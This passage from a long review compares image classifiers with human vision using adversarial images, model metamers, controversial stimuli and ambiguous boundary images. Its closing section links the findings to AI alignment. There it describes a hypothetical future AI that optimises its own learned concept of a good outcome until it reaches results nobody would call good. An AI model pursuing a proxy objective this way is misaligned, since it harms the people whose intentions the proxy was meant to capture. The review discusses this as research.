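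In an fMRI study, *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) found a different mismatch, between the labels AlexNet outputs and what its layers encode. They made two adversarial versions of each of 40 photographs. One looked like noise to people, but AlexNet gave it the photograph's label with over 99% confidence. The other looked almost like the photograph to people, but AlexNet gave it a wrong label, so people and AlexNet grouped the images in opposite ways.

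Three people, including one member of the research team, viewed all 120 images in a scanner. According to the 2018 preprint of the same study, the researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare each adversarial set with the photographs, separately within the brain and within AlexNet. They did not use it to compare the brain with AlexNet directly. A high correlation means that an adversarial set preserves the relations among the original photographs.

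In the brain, these correlations largely followed what people saw, so the perturbed photographs resembled the originals more than the noise images did. In AlexNet, no layer before the output grouped the images the way the network's labels did. AlexNet and people therefore clearly differ in their answers, but not at every stage of processing. This fits Fort and Lakshminarayanan's finding that perturbations that change a network's label often leave its earlier layers unaffected.

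Zhang, Duan and colleagues also used the scans for the photographs to fit models that predict brain responses from AlexNet's activity. These models could predict responses to the perturbed photographs but not to the noise images. The study included only three people, and AlexNet is an old, non-robust network, so the result is little evidence of how a robust network would compare.

### How both results can hold

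A network can control neurons and still encode most pictures differently. Imagine that a network's decision depends on one feature, s, while a monkey's depends on s and on another feature, m, that the network ignores:

network = s  
monkey = 0.27s + 0.96m

If s and m vary independently across ordinary pictures, each with a standard deviation of 1, the two decisions correlate at only about 0.27. Yet an image optimised to raise s by 5 while leaving m unchanged raises the monkey's decision variable by 1.35, which is in the predicted direction and more than a standard deviation. This happens because optimisation exaggerates the shared feature, s, while in ordinary pictures the monkey's decision depends mostly on its other feature, m. Reznik and colleagues warn about this kind of partial correspondence.

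The fitting step increases the difference between the two kinds of result. In a control experiment, researchers choose weights to match each neuron, so the fitted model can use network features that have little influence on the network's own categories. Decision variable correlation uses the axis that best separates the categories in each system, without adjusting the network to resemble the monkey.

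IT contains about 10 million neurons, but Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues typically steered only ten sites, chosen because they responded reliably to images. Their result shows that a robust network can find image changes that affect those sites' responses. They left to future experiments how well the method would work on a pattern across thousands of neurons, and whether the monkey would then see anything different.

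## Do images a network treats as the same look the same to people?

A pure yellow light and a mixture of red and green light can look identical, although their wavelengths differ. Vision scientists call such a pair metamers. As Kamao, Ono and colleagues recount in *MAME* (2026), such matches showed that human colour vision depends on three types of sensor. A spectrum measured every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700 contains 31 numbers, but the eye reduces it to three. That leaves 28 independent ways to change the light slightly without changing its colour.

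Network layers discard information too. If small changes to d input values can affect a layer in only r independent ways, then d − r independent directions of change leave its activity almost unchanged. The last layer of ResNet50 before the output has 2,048 values, so an image of 150,528 values has at least 148,480 such directions. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same count for networks that process graphs. Researchers use model metamers to test whether people ignore the same differences as the network.

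### Making a model metamer

Feather and colleagues match the activity of a whole layer. They minimise the distance

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A is the layer's activity for a photograph and A′ its activity for the synthesised image.

1. Record A for the photograph.
2. Start a new image from grey noise.
3. Compute the gradient of the distance with respect to the pixels, and change the image to reduce the distance.
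4. Repeat for 24,000 steps, halving the maximum step size every 3,000.
5. Keep the image only if its activity matches the photograph's far better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of training images, and the network gives both the same label.

Each layer depends only on the layers before it, so if two images produce closely matching responses at one layer, their responses also match closely at every later layer, including the output. Earlier layers can still respond differently to the two images. The main experiments used no image prior.

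They then asked people to name the object rather than judge whether the metamer and the photograph looked identical. A person can notice that two pictures of a chair have different lighting, even if lighting plays no part in recognising the chair. Most of the networks learned only to recognise objects, so they could fail an identity test just by ignoring such differences. If people can't name the object, however, the network has discarded differences that people need to recognise it. Correct naming is weaker evidence that a network represents images as people do. A "network" that merely copied its input would pass every time, because its only metamer would be the photograph itself.

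In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), people see a scene and later make the stricter judgement of whether a generated scene is the same one. The generated scenes they accept help to show what they retained from the original.

### Recognition falls from layer to layer

Feather and colleagues made metamers of 400 photographs in 16 categories. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, then clicked on one of 16 icons to choose its category. The analysis included 270 people across 12 experiments. Nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph, so participants couldn't recognise a metamer by remembering the original.

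For ten networks with standard training, five of them trained on datasets larger than the usual 1,000-category ImageNet, people's accuracy at recognising metamers fell from layer to layer and ended near chance. The networks still recognised their own metamers as accurately as the photographs. People easily recognised metamers from early layers, but these looked much like the originals. Many from late layers looked like noise, and people's errors on them had no detectable pattern. Consistent errors, such as mistaking bears for dogs, would have shown that the images contained some animal-like features.

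The same mismatch occurred with sound. Two networks had learned to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip, and participants typed their answer from a list of 793 words. Metamers from late layers sounded like noise, and people could seldom identify the word.

Training with labels doesn't explain the mismatch either. Feather and colleagues tested four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels to represent different crops of one image similarly. Their late-layer metamers were about as hard to recognise as those of networks trained with labels. Training networks on images with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape, also didn't make the metamers easier to recognise.

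Across 26 visual networks, how well a network predicted brain activity did not correlate significantly with how recognisable its metamers were, in any of four visual areas of the monkey brain. This fits the control experiments in the previous section. Metamers reveal features that the network ignores, and ordinary photographs may never vary those features separately.

### What adversarial training improves

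Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable in every visual network that Feather and colleagues tried, but training with random changes of the same size did not. People still recognised late-layer metamers less well than photographs, and they were choosing from 16 categories, which makes even badly distorted images easier to identify.

The improvement was not guaranteed, because adversarial examples and metamers reveal opposite failures. An adversarial perturbation changes the network's output but not a person's answer, whereas people respond differently to a bad metamer even though the network's output stays the same. Reducing a network's sensitivity to changes that people ignore does not necessarily make it respond to more of the changes they notice.

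One possible link is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint patterns and more on strong features, as described earlier. To match the activity of such a network, an image would have to reproduce those strong features, which people can see. If so, one might expect more robust networks to have more recognisable metamers, but among 25 adversarially trained networks the correlation between robustness and recognisability was only 0.31 and not significant.

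Two modified versions of AlexNet show more clearly that robustness alone doesn't determine how recognisable a network's metamers are. One smooths its internal signals before reducing their resolution, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. The other starts with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex, with noise added to their output during training. Both resisted attacks about equally well, but people recognised the smoothing network's metamers more often, by a large margin in the middle layers and a small one at the end. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes metamers more recognisable, but they don't identify what it is.

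A smoothness prior made metamers from an ordinary AlexNet easier for people to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than those from an adversarially trained AlexNet.

### Quirks of a single network

Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to all the other networks to test whether networks differ from people in the same way. For example, if every network ignored outlines while people relied on them, a metamer with the wrong outline would baffle people, but other networks would still label it correctly.

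Like people, other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet50. Across 219 layers of the visual networks, people's accuracy on a layer's metamers correlated strongly with the average accuracy of other networks. When other networks can't recognise a layer's metamers, that layer must have discarded differences that those networks use, so its invariances are specific to its own network.

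Depth explains some of this correlation, since metamers from early layers look like photographs and are easy for both people and networks to recognise. But the agreement also holds when comparing networks. Adversarial training made a network's metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise, and so did smoothing in AlexNet's middle layers. Adversarial training seems to remove idiosyncratic invariances, since adding new ones peculiar to robust networks would not have helped other networks recognise the metamers.

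The result doesn't rule out invariances that all networks share and people lack. If one network's own invariances have already made an image look like noise, we can't tell whether the shared ones would also have made it unrecognisable.

People may have individual quirks, as discussed earlier, but Feather and colleagues doubt that these are unavoidable, because changes to training and architecture reduced them in networks. They also suggest that brains may discard less information than networks do. A brain could represent what an object is separately from its pose, and so recognise a chair from any angle while still registering the angle.

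### Why earlier studies disagreed

Some studies had found that the late layers of ordinary networks share almost nothing with human perception, while others had produced recognisable images from similar layers. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, trace the conflict mainly to the loss, the quantity that the algorithm minimises:

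loss = ‖g(photo) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(photo)‖ + λR(x)

Here g is the layer's activity, x the synthesised image, and λ the weight of an extra term R. With R = 0, only the match in layer activity matters. R can also be an image prior, which favours natural-looking results, or an adversarial term, which favours images that look unlike the photograph.

A simplified example shows why the choice matters. Each image has two features, outline and fur, both scored from 0 to 5, and the layer encodes only the outline. The photograph scores 3 for outline and 4 for fur.

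| Starting image (outline, fur) | Extra term | Result (outline, fur) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (0, 1) | None | 3, 1 |
| Another animal (1, 5) | None | 3, 5 |
| The photograph (3, 4) | None | 3, 4 |
| Noise (0, 1) | Prior that favours fur of 4 | 3, 4 |
| Noise (0, 1) | Adversarial | 3, 0 |

All of these results produce the same response in the layer. Without an extra term, the gradient for fur is zero, so the fur keeps its starting value. A prior can supply the right fur even though the network doesn't encode it, and an adversarial term pushes the fur as far from the right value as possible. If the layer encoded both outline and fur, a perfect match would require outline 3 and fur 4 in every row.

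Nanda and colleagues found similar differences in real networks. They started from noise and measured how often the resulting image was closer to the photograph than to the starting noise. They measured closeness with LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual similarity based on neural networks.

| Network | No extra term | Image prior | Adversarial term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50, ImageNet | 0% | 16% | 0% |
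| Robust ResNet50, ImageNet | 51% | 46% | 14% |
| Ordinary ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| Robust ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 63% | 79% | 0% |

The near-zero scores in the last column are weaker evidence than they seem, because the adversarial term maximised each image's LPIPS distance from the photograph and the scores were then computed with LPIPS. No one asked people to judge these images. Adding a term can also compromise the match itself, as Feather and colleagues found when they added a smoothness prior.

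When people judged the images made without an extra term, they said 99.5% of the robust ResNet50's images looked more like the photograph than like the starting noise, compared with 5.3% of the ordinary ResNet50's. In a harder test, they matched 97% of the robust network's images to the right photograph among three similar ones, where chance was 33%. LPIPS ranked the networks in much the same order as people did, but its scores for robust networks were often far too low.

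These human judgements suggest that robustness alone doesn't make a network's invariances match people's. On CIFAR-10, a robust ResNet18 and a robust VGG16 resisted attacks about equally well, with robust accuracies of 51% and 48%. But people chose the photograph for 96% of the ResNet18's images and only 39% of the VGG16's.

Nanda and colleagues report that the starting image hardly matters. The comparison they show uses two kinds of random noise, both with the adversarial term, and most scores with that term were already near zero. It therefore provides little evidence about starting images that contain objects. Feather and colleagues describe attacks that slightly change a photograph of one object until the network's activity matches its activity for a different object. In informal tests, people still saw the original object.

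Both teams favour starting from noise without an extra term when comparing networks. The resulting images show what the layer itself preserves. Adding an adversarial term makes the test harder by searching for any image that the network treats as a match but people would not. A single clear example is enough to show that the network's invariances differ from people's.

### Matching several networks at once

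A metamer that has to match several networks must keep whatever any of them uses. This reduces the effect of any one network's quirks, because another network may use the detail that the first ignores. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, optimised each image on one network for ten steps, moved on to the next, and cycled through the group for 40,000 steps in total.

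On average, other networks recognised 41.9% of the resulting late-layer metamers, compared with fewer than 20% in most earlier experiments. The benefit depended on architecture. The researchers found late-layer images from groups of convolutional networks recognisable, but not those from groups of ordinary transformers. Robust transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often mislabelled.

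Lukas and colleagues did not test people. Even if people recognised every image, the result would apply to the group of networks as a whole, not to each network in it. One network might preserve outlines and another fur, so the joint metamer could look right even if neither network's own metamers did. Joint matching also can't restore a detail that every network in the group ignores.

Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, fitted 80 networks from 15 architecture families to brain scans of eight people, separately for the primary visual cortex and a later area called hV4. For each target photograph, they synthesised one image per family, requiring all the models in that family to predict nearly the same brain response to the image as to the photograph.

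They then tested each image on the other families. An error of 0 means identical predicted responses, and 1 is the average squared difference between responses to two different photographs. The error averaged 0.087 within the family that made the image and 0.413 in other families. Joint constraints therefore did not remove the quirks specific to each family, even though all the models for a given person and brain area had learned to predict the same scans.

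Models fitted to other people showed much the same pattern on the same images, with an average correlation of 0.872. This suggests the quirks come largely from the networks' features rather than from chance errors in fitting one person's scans.

Transfer between families was also sometimes lopsided. Images made with VGG networks preserved other families' predictions relatively well, but other families' images preserved VGG's predictions poorly. This would happen if VGG networks responded to most of what the other families respond to, and to other features as well. But the families ranged in size from one network to 15, and some may have been harder to match, so the method could explain part of the imbalance. Ono and colleagues did not collect new brain scans or show the images to people, so whether joint constraints bring these models closer to human perception remains untested.

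### Looking for human metamers directly

Kamao and colleagues looked for differences that people ignore, which model metamers can't reveal. They started from a photograph and altered it until people could just notice the change. They derived the directions of change from texture-like statistics of an early, a middle and a late layer of a robust ResNet50. Participants saw the photograph and its altered version in random order for 200 milliseconds each, then judged which of the two matched a third image. The computer used their answers to choose the next change.

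People were less sensitive to image changes based on early-layer statistics than to changes based on late-layer statistics, measured relative to how much each statistic varies across photographs. Kamao and colleagues take this as a sign that the network matches human vision less well in its early processing. This is compatible with Feather and colleagues' finding that early-layer metamers were the easiest to recognise, because an early layer can preserve everything people need to name an object and also respond to differences that people cannot see.

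## Do networks and people draw category boundaries in the same place?

A category boundary marks where differences between images change a network's label, whereas metamers show which differences the network ignores. Two systems can assign matching labels to every photograph in a test set and still have different boundaries, because few photographs lie close to a boundary. Researchers can look for such differences by showing people controversial stimuli, which are images that two networks confidently label differently.

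### Searching for a disagreement

Let f and g be two networks, and choose a different target label for each, such as A = "lion" for f and B = "golden retriever" for g. The search tries to make this loss as small as possible:

loss(x) = −log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

For an image x, f(A | x) is the probability that f assigns to "lion", and g(B | x) is the probability that g assigns to "golden retriever". The table gives worked examples for three invented images, using natural logarithms.

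| Image | f: "lion" | g: "golden retriever" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a lion | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 + 4.61 = 4.63 |
| Picture that leaves both networks undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39 |
| Controversial stimulus | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 + 0.11 = 0.16 |

The photograph has the highest loss because both networks classify it as a lion. The loss approaches zero only when each network gives its own target a probability near 1. The logarithm focuses the search on whichever network is further from its target, because raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the loss by 0.69, while raising one from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers it by only 0.01.

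Golan and colleagues used a related score for networks that judge each label separately and can therefore detect a 3 and a 7 in the same image. Their score is the smallest of four numbers:

min { f(A), 1 − f(B), g(B), 1 − g(A) }

If f gives 0.95 to its own target but also 0.90 to the other target, the second number is 0.10, so the whole score can be at most 0.10. If the two networks had exactly the same boundary between A and B, no image would score well.

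### Why disagreement is worth more than agreement

We can treat each network's probabilities as predictions of what a person will answer, assuming there are only two labels. For the controversial stimulus above, f gives "lion" a probability of 0.95 and g gives it 0.10, so one person who answers "lion" shifts the odds in favour of f by a factor of 9.5. For the photograph, f gives "lion" a probability of 0.98 and g gives it 0.99. Even ten people who all answer "lion" barely change the odds, multiplying them by about 0.9.

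An image that all the networks classify the same way can reveal an error they share, as the nonsense images did, but it can't show which network is closer to people. Distorted photographs are also becoming less useful for making that comparison. *LAION-C* (2025), a test with strong artificial distortions, reports that the best vision models now match or beat people's accuracy, even on distortions that were probably absent from their training data.

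Controversial stimuli also avoid the assumption behind adversarial examples that a small change leaves the correct label unchanged. Nobody needs to know the correct label in advance, because people's answers determine which network is wrong. In *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, an interview from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Kriegeskorte adds that both networks can be wrong. One may classify an image as a 3 and the other as a 7 when people see nothing in it.

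### Digits and small photographs

Golan and colleagues compared nine models trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and seven trained on small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10). Most were discriminative and learned only to tell the categories apart. Others were generative and learned what the images in each category look like. The leading generative model, ABS, has a separate model of each digit. It finds the version of each digit that best matches a new image, then favours the digit with the closest match.

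The researchers started from random noise and searched for controversial images, on which the two models in a pair would disagree. They chose 20 images for each pair, 720 in total for digits and 420 for photographs, and mixed in some ordinary test images. Thirty people rated the digits. Sixty rated the photographs, in two groups that saw different sets of controversial images. Participants rated how likely each of the ten categories was to be present in each image. A model's score was the average correlation between its probabilities and each person's ratings.

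Images synthesised to make two ordinary discriminative networks detect different digits usually looked meaningless, so people's ratings disagreed with both networks. One of these networks had been trained with letters, scrambled digits and pieces of photographs as examples of non-digits, but it still detected digits in meaningless images. When a discriminative network was paired with ABS, the image almost always showed a readable digit, which was the one ABS had detected.

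| Place | Digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Best | ABS (generative) | JEM-20 (partly generative) |
| Next | A simpler generative model, a network that classifies by reconstructing the image, and one robust network | Two robust networks |
| Behind these | The other discriminative networks, including a second robust one | Ordinary discriminative networks, then the simpler generative model |

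No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other participants' ratings did, so none reached the lower bound of the noise ceiling.

Golan and colleagues tested other explanations for the success of ABS. ABS has one network per digit, but ten discriminative networks arranged the same way were no more like people than a single one. ABS also still matched people better than discriminative networks that used features learned from ImageNet photographs, and it kept its advantage when the search started from real digits.

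The case for generative models is weaker for photographs. JEM-20 has the same architecture as one of the ordinary networks, which makes the two a good comparison, but it also learned to model the images as well as their labels, and it adjusts its representation of each image in 20 steps before answering. On the controversial photographs alone, it did not differ significantly from the robust networks. Its overall lead over them came from ordinary photographs, on which another discriminative network did better still. The pattern was reversed for digits, where ABS predicted people's ratings of ordinary images less well than the discriminative networks did. A correct model of human vision should do best on both controversial and ordinary images. Kriegeskorte nevertheless concludes in the interview that human vision combines fast discriminative recognition with generative computation, which the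 digit results support more clearly than the photograph results do.

The instructions may also have affected the ratings of photographs. In pilot runs, some people gave zero to every image that wasn't natural, so the researchers told participants that each image contained hints of at least one category, and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise. This encouraged people to find something in images they might otherwise have rejected.

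### Four robust networks against one another

Robust networks did fairly well in that experiment, but when two of them competed, people often couldn't recognise the images. Such images are of little use for studying boundaries between categories, because classifiers learn to separate lions from dogs, not lions from meaningless patterns. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among pictures from BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. A list of 128 numbers determines the details of each picture, and two more numbers set the mixture of the two target categories.

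The study used two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. All four were adversarially trained on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Their accuracy is 71% to 80% on unaltered photographs and 42% to 62% under strong attack.

1. Choose two of the four networks and two of eight categories, such as "lion" and "container ship", and give each network a different target.
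2. Draw 22 lists of 130 numbers at random, and have BigGAN turn each into a picture.
3. Compute the loss for each picture, and shift the random draw towards the lists that gave the lowest losses.
4. Repeat for up to 500 rounds.
5. Run the search eight times for each combination of networks and targets, and keep the three most controversial pictures.

Six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of categories gave 1,008 pictures. The evolutionary search does not use gradients, so it avoids the misleading gradients that made the multi-resolution classifier look more robust than it was.

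Sixty people each judged 168 pictures online, without a time limit, and every picture received ten judgements. Participants chose between the two target categories and marked each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. They didn't know that the two labels came from rival networks.

| What predicted a person's answer | Pictures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Those that targeted it | 48.6% to 51.3% |
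| The majority of the other nine people | The same pictures | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | Those that targeted two other networks | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, on average | All 1,008 | 67.3% |
| One other person, on average | All 1,008 | 81.3% |

### What the 50% means

The 50% average in the first row doesn't show how well robust networks match human categories, because it would be the same whether all four networks were very close to human vision or nothing like it. The two networks that a picture targets always give opposite answers, and people could choose only between those two answers, so each choice agrees with exactly one of the networks. Since every network took part in the same number of contests, the average over the four has to be 50%, whatever people answer.

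The networks could still have differed in how well they matched people. Reznik and colleagues simulated this by generating artificial answers from each network's own predictions, with as much variation as between real people. The network used to generate the answers scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the pictures that targeted it. If one network had matched real people 86% of the time, the other three would have averaged 38%. With real people's answers, no network came close to 86%. In the six contests, one side received between 42.1% and 57.9% of the answers, and none of the splits differed significantly from even.

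People mostly agreed with one another about the pictures, which would be unlikely if the networks' boundaries were only slightly wrong. In a series of pictures that change gradually from a frog into a lion, for example, people might switch from "frog" to "lion" halfway, one network a little earlier and another a little later. The two networks would then disagree only about pictures near the middle, where people would be unsure too. But even when all ten people gave the same answer, each network matched it only 45% to 55% of the time. When a participant was certain, the majority of the others gave the same answer about 93% of the time, while the networks stayed close to 50%. So each network confidently gave a different answer from people on many pictures that people found clear, none of them much less often than the others.

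Participants had only two options, so their choices don't show that an object clearly resembled the label they picked. A strange shape may look more like a frog than a ship without looking much like a frog, as with the golden blob that people preferred to call a bagel. Some of the objects were easy to recognise on informal inspection, but others were ambiguous or hard to describe. The confidence ratings help only partly, because someone can be certain which of two labels fits better and still think that neither fits well.

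Reznik and colleagues also computed a score that gives more weight to confident answers from both people and networks. It runs from −1 to 1, where zero means no relation, and the four networks' scores do not have to average zero. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.10, both significantly above zero, while the two transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero. The convolutional networks were therefore slightly more confident when people agreed with them, which is a weak form of correspondence.

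### Networks that the search did not target

Networks that were not used to make a picture can agree or disagree with people about it, so their scores are a better measure of how similar the two are. All four of the original networks agreed with people more often than chance on pictures that targeted the others. The 17 additional networks, all highly ranked in a public comparison of robust classifiers, agreed with people between 60.7% and 73.2% of the time. Their average of 67.3% is a little over halfway from chance to the 81.3% agreement between two people.

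Choosing pictures because two networks disagree about them lowers those networks' average agreement with people, even if they are no worse than other networks. Suppose every network labels 90% of BigGAN's pictures as people do and makes its errors independently of the others. If a search keeps only pictures on which two networks give opposite answers, exactly one of them matches people on each picture, so their average drops to 50%. A third network still matches people on 90% of them. The real networks also did better on pictures that targeted other networks, which fits the model-specific invariances found with metamers. But they matched people on only about 67% of those pictures, so either the pictures are hard for robust networks in general or the networks share some of their errors.

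Two of the 17 networks agreed with each other on 67.2% of the pictures, no more often than a network agreed with a person. If the networks had all learned the same non-human boundary, they should have agreed much more, so their errors seem to be largely specific to each network. The pictures may exaggerate these differences, though, because they were designed to make robust networks disagree.

Among the 17 networks, agreement with people had no significant relation to robustness, accuracy on unaltered photographs or number of weights (rank correlations between −0.31 and 0.15). With so few networks, however, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relation could have gone undetected. All 17 were also already robust, so the result only concerns whether more robustness helps. It doesn't contradict the evidence that adversarial training makes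 a network's images more meaningful to people than an ordinary network's.

Reznik and colleagues argue that the mismatch arises because adversarial training directly constrains a network's answers only close to the training photographs. In the large space beyond them, different networks can place the boundary between "lion" and "golden retriever" differently. Classifiers that also model the images might be more constrained there, but it is still unknown how their boundaries compare with people's at the scale of ImageNet.

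### Does the search distort the comparison?

One objection is that an optimiser can find rare failures in any system, so a score on these pictures exaggerates the difference between networks and people. The score is not an error rate for everyday photographs. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022), which applies the method to faces, compares controversial stimuli to a "magnifying glass" and recommends using the scores to compare models with one another, not as an absolute measure of how good they are.

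It is harder to say how rare the failures are. Eight runs per combination supplied 991 of the 1,008 pictures that Reznik and colleagues needed, so the search usually found a disagreement. But each run could examine up to 11,000 pictures, and finding one failure among that many doesn't show that failures are common. A sample of unoptimised BigGAN pictures would give a better idea of how often robust networks and people disagree.

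Another objection is that nobody can run the same search on a human brain. This is a good reason not to compare the 50% in the first row of the table with the agreement between people, but it applies less to the 67.3%, since the search didn't target those 17 networks either. Still, they learned from the same photographs as the targeted networks, by similar methods, so they may share some of the same weaknesses. A closer comparison would show people pictures optimised to mislead other people. Wei and colleagues came nearest to this with networks fitted to individuals.

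The generator also matters, because the search explores only the intermediate forms that BigGAN can produce when it mixes the two target categories. People and networks might disagree more, or less, about forms from another source, and a different network might rank first.

### Controversial faces

Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, used faces to test the effects of both the search and the generator. They trained six networks with the same architecture on different tasks. Two learned to identify people, one from photographs and one from computer-generated faces. Another two learned to compress and reconstruct faces, again one from each kind of image. The fifth learned to recover the shape, texture, pose and lighting behind a generated face (inverse rendering). The sixth learned the object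 categories of ImageNet.

The researchers measured similarity instead of category labels. Each of 864 people saw six pairs of faces at a time and arranged the pairs by how different the two faces in each pair looked. The researchers picked the faces at random for half of the sets and optimised them for the other half so that the six networks would rank the pairs differently. They trained several copies of each network from different random starting weights, and in the optimisation they favoured faces on which copies of the same network agreed but different networks disagreed. This reduces the risk that a disagreement reflects the quirks of a single copy, which Reznik and colleagues could not rule out because they had only one copy of each network.

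| Faces | Chosen at random | Optimised for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated, seen from the front | No significant differences between networks | Two networks trained on generated faces fall behind the other four |
| Computer-generated, seen from different angles | Some networks better than others | Inverse rendering and reconstruction of photographs ahead of the rest |
| Photorealistic, from the generator StyleGAN3 | Identifying people in photographs ahead of the rest | Identifying people in photographs and recognising objects ahead of the rest |

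Within each type of face, the optimised pairs mostly enlarged the differences between networks and left their order largely unchanged. This is some reassurance about the first objection, because a search that picked out irrelevant oddities could easily have changed the order. The order did change with the type of face. The network trained on inverse rendering was among the best with generated faces but not with photorealistic ones. In the 2022 experiment, which also used generated faces, it had beaten all five of its rivals on the optimised pairs, so someone who read only that experiment might have thought it the best model of human face perception. In the larger study, three networks shared the lead when results were averaged over all conditions: those trained on inverse rendering, identification from photographs and object recognition. All six networks stayed below the noise ceiling.

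This suggests that the generator is a greater reason for caution about Reznik and colleagues' result than the search is. Another generator might show differences among the four networks that came out about equal with BigGAN. It would be less likely to remove the whole gap between networks and people, which appeared with every type of face.

### Images that leave a network undecided

Two other studies started from a single network's boundary. They synthesised images that the network rates as equally likely to belong to either of two categories, like the undecided picture in the first table. If people have the same boundary, they should also be split between the two categories.

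Wei and colleagues made their ambiguous digits in this way or by generating images that two networks classified differently. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did the same for facial expressions in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*. They generated 1,678 faces that a network placed between two of six emotions, such as anger and fear. Each face appeared for a fifth of a second, and 66 people chose one of the six emotions.

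For nearly 80% of the faces, the two intended emotions together received more than 60% of the answers. Random answers would have given them 33%, so the faces clearly resembled what the researchers intended. But the 80% includes both faces that divided people, with more than a quarter choosing each emotion, and faces for which nearly everyone who chose one of the two emotions chose the same one. A face that almost everybody calls angry is not on the human boundary between anger and fear, even if it is on the network's. The figure for digits is also close to 80% and has the same ambiguity.

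A more direct test is whether the images that leave a network most uncertain also divide people most. Deng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.26 between the two for one emotion classifier, and Wei and colleagues found 0.08 for one digit classifier. Both figures are low, which is partly to be expected because the researchers chose images that were difficult for networks, leaving less variation to correlate. After further training on people's answers, the correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.74. People's uncertainty therefore follows a pattern that a network can learn, but these two classifiers had learned little of it from training on the correct labels alone.

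## What does this say about whether AI systems share human concepts?

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, have used these images to argue that a future system's concepts could match human ones in familiar cases but not in extreme ones. If such a system planned and acted to bring about whatever scored highest on its own version of a concept such as "a good outcome", the result could be something nobody would call good. Image synthesis is a harmless way to look for such a mismatch.

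### The argument from extreme examples

The comparison came up in a discussion of an essay by Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk. She questioned the argument that human values are so complex and fragile that a slightly wrong description of them would lead to a worthless future. Someone who writes the description by hand might forget boredom, for example, and get a universe that repeats one pleasant experience for ever. Grace thought machine learning was less likely to produce such errors, since a network that has learned to draw faces doesn't leave out the nostrils.

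A commenter suggested testing this optimism by checking whether the image that most strongly triggers a classifier's "cat" output looks like a cat to us. Adversarial perturbations show that a network's concept of a cat differs from ours somewhere, but perhaps only a deliberate attacker would find the differences. A system that optimises for its own concept of the good searches for whatever scores highest, not for disagreements with people. If the highest-scoring image does look like a cat, then by analogy the future that a learned system rates highest might be pretty good too.

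The worry here is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises it. How badly the measure fails depends on which images the search can reach. Suppose a classifier's score for a photograph is its real catlikeness, with a standard deviation of 2, plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, both normally distributed. Real catlikeness then makes up 4/4.25, or 94%, of the variance in the scores. On average, it also accounts for 94% of the top photograph's lead over a typical one, whether the search covers a thousand photographs or a million. But if the search can change pixels freely, it may find a pattern that occurs in no photograph and raises the error by 50, which is enough for an image with no catlikeness to get the top score.

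The answer to the commenter's question is no for an ordinary network without an image prior, because the optimised image usually looks like noise. The answer is often yes for a robust network, since people usually chose the intended animal even when Gaziv and colleagues started from noise. However, these searches stopped after a fixed number of steps or at a fixed distance from the starting image, so nobody knows what the highest-scoring possible image looks like for any network.

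Critics of Grace's comparison reply that drawing faces is the wrong task, because a face generator produces typical faces and never has to find the highest-scoring one. A system that chose its actions by score would need a score that stays accurate under a powerful search. One possible compromise is to weigh the score against how typical the outcome is, as an image prior does. But such a system would favour outcomes that resemble the past, and some very good futures may look strange to us now.

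### Would different minds settle on the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect AI systems to share human concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. To predict when a train will arrive, for example, you need its position and speed but not the positions of its atoms. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide range of minds will converge on roughly the same ones. A network that learned enough about the world would then acquire something close to our concept of a cat, because that concept is useful to anyone.

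A commenter on Wentworth's post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objects that languages, cultures and academic fields use different abstractions even though human brains are nearly identical. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems that have the same goals and explore the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. The first might learn the concept "blue" when the second does not, because only the first can observe colour.

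Image classifiers have a similar handicap, because they learn from still photographs and never touch or move anything. In the discussion of Grace's essay, one participant predicted that networks with much richer experience would learn roughly the human concept of a tree. Another accepted this for trees but not for values, and thought a match would help little with safety unless someone could verify it.

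The experiments with controversial stimuli count against a strong form of the hypothesis. Robust networks trained on the same photographs agreed with one another no more often than with people. A weaker form could still be true, because two visual systems might both benefit from grouping cats together and still disagree about a strange shape that would never appear in a photograph.

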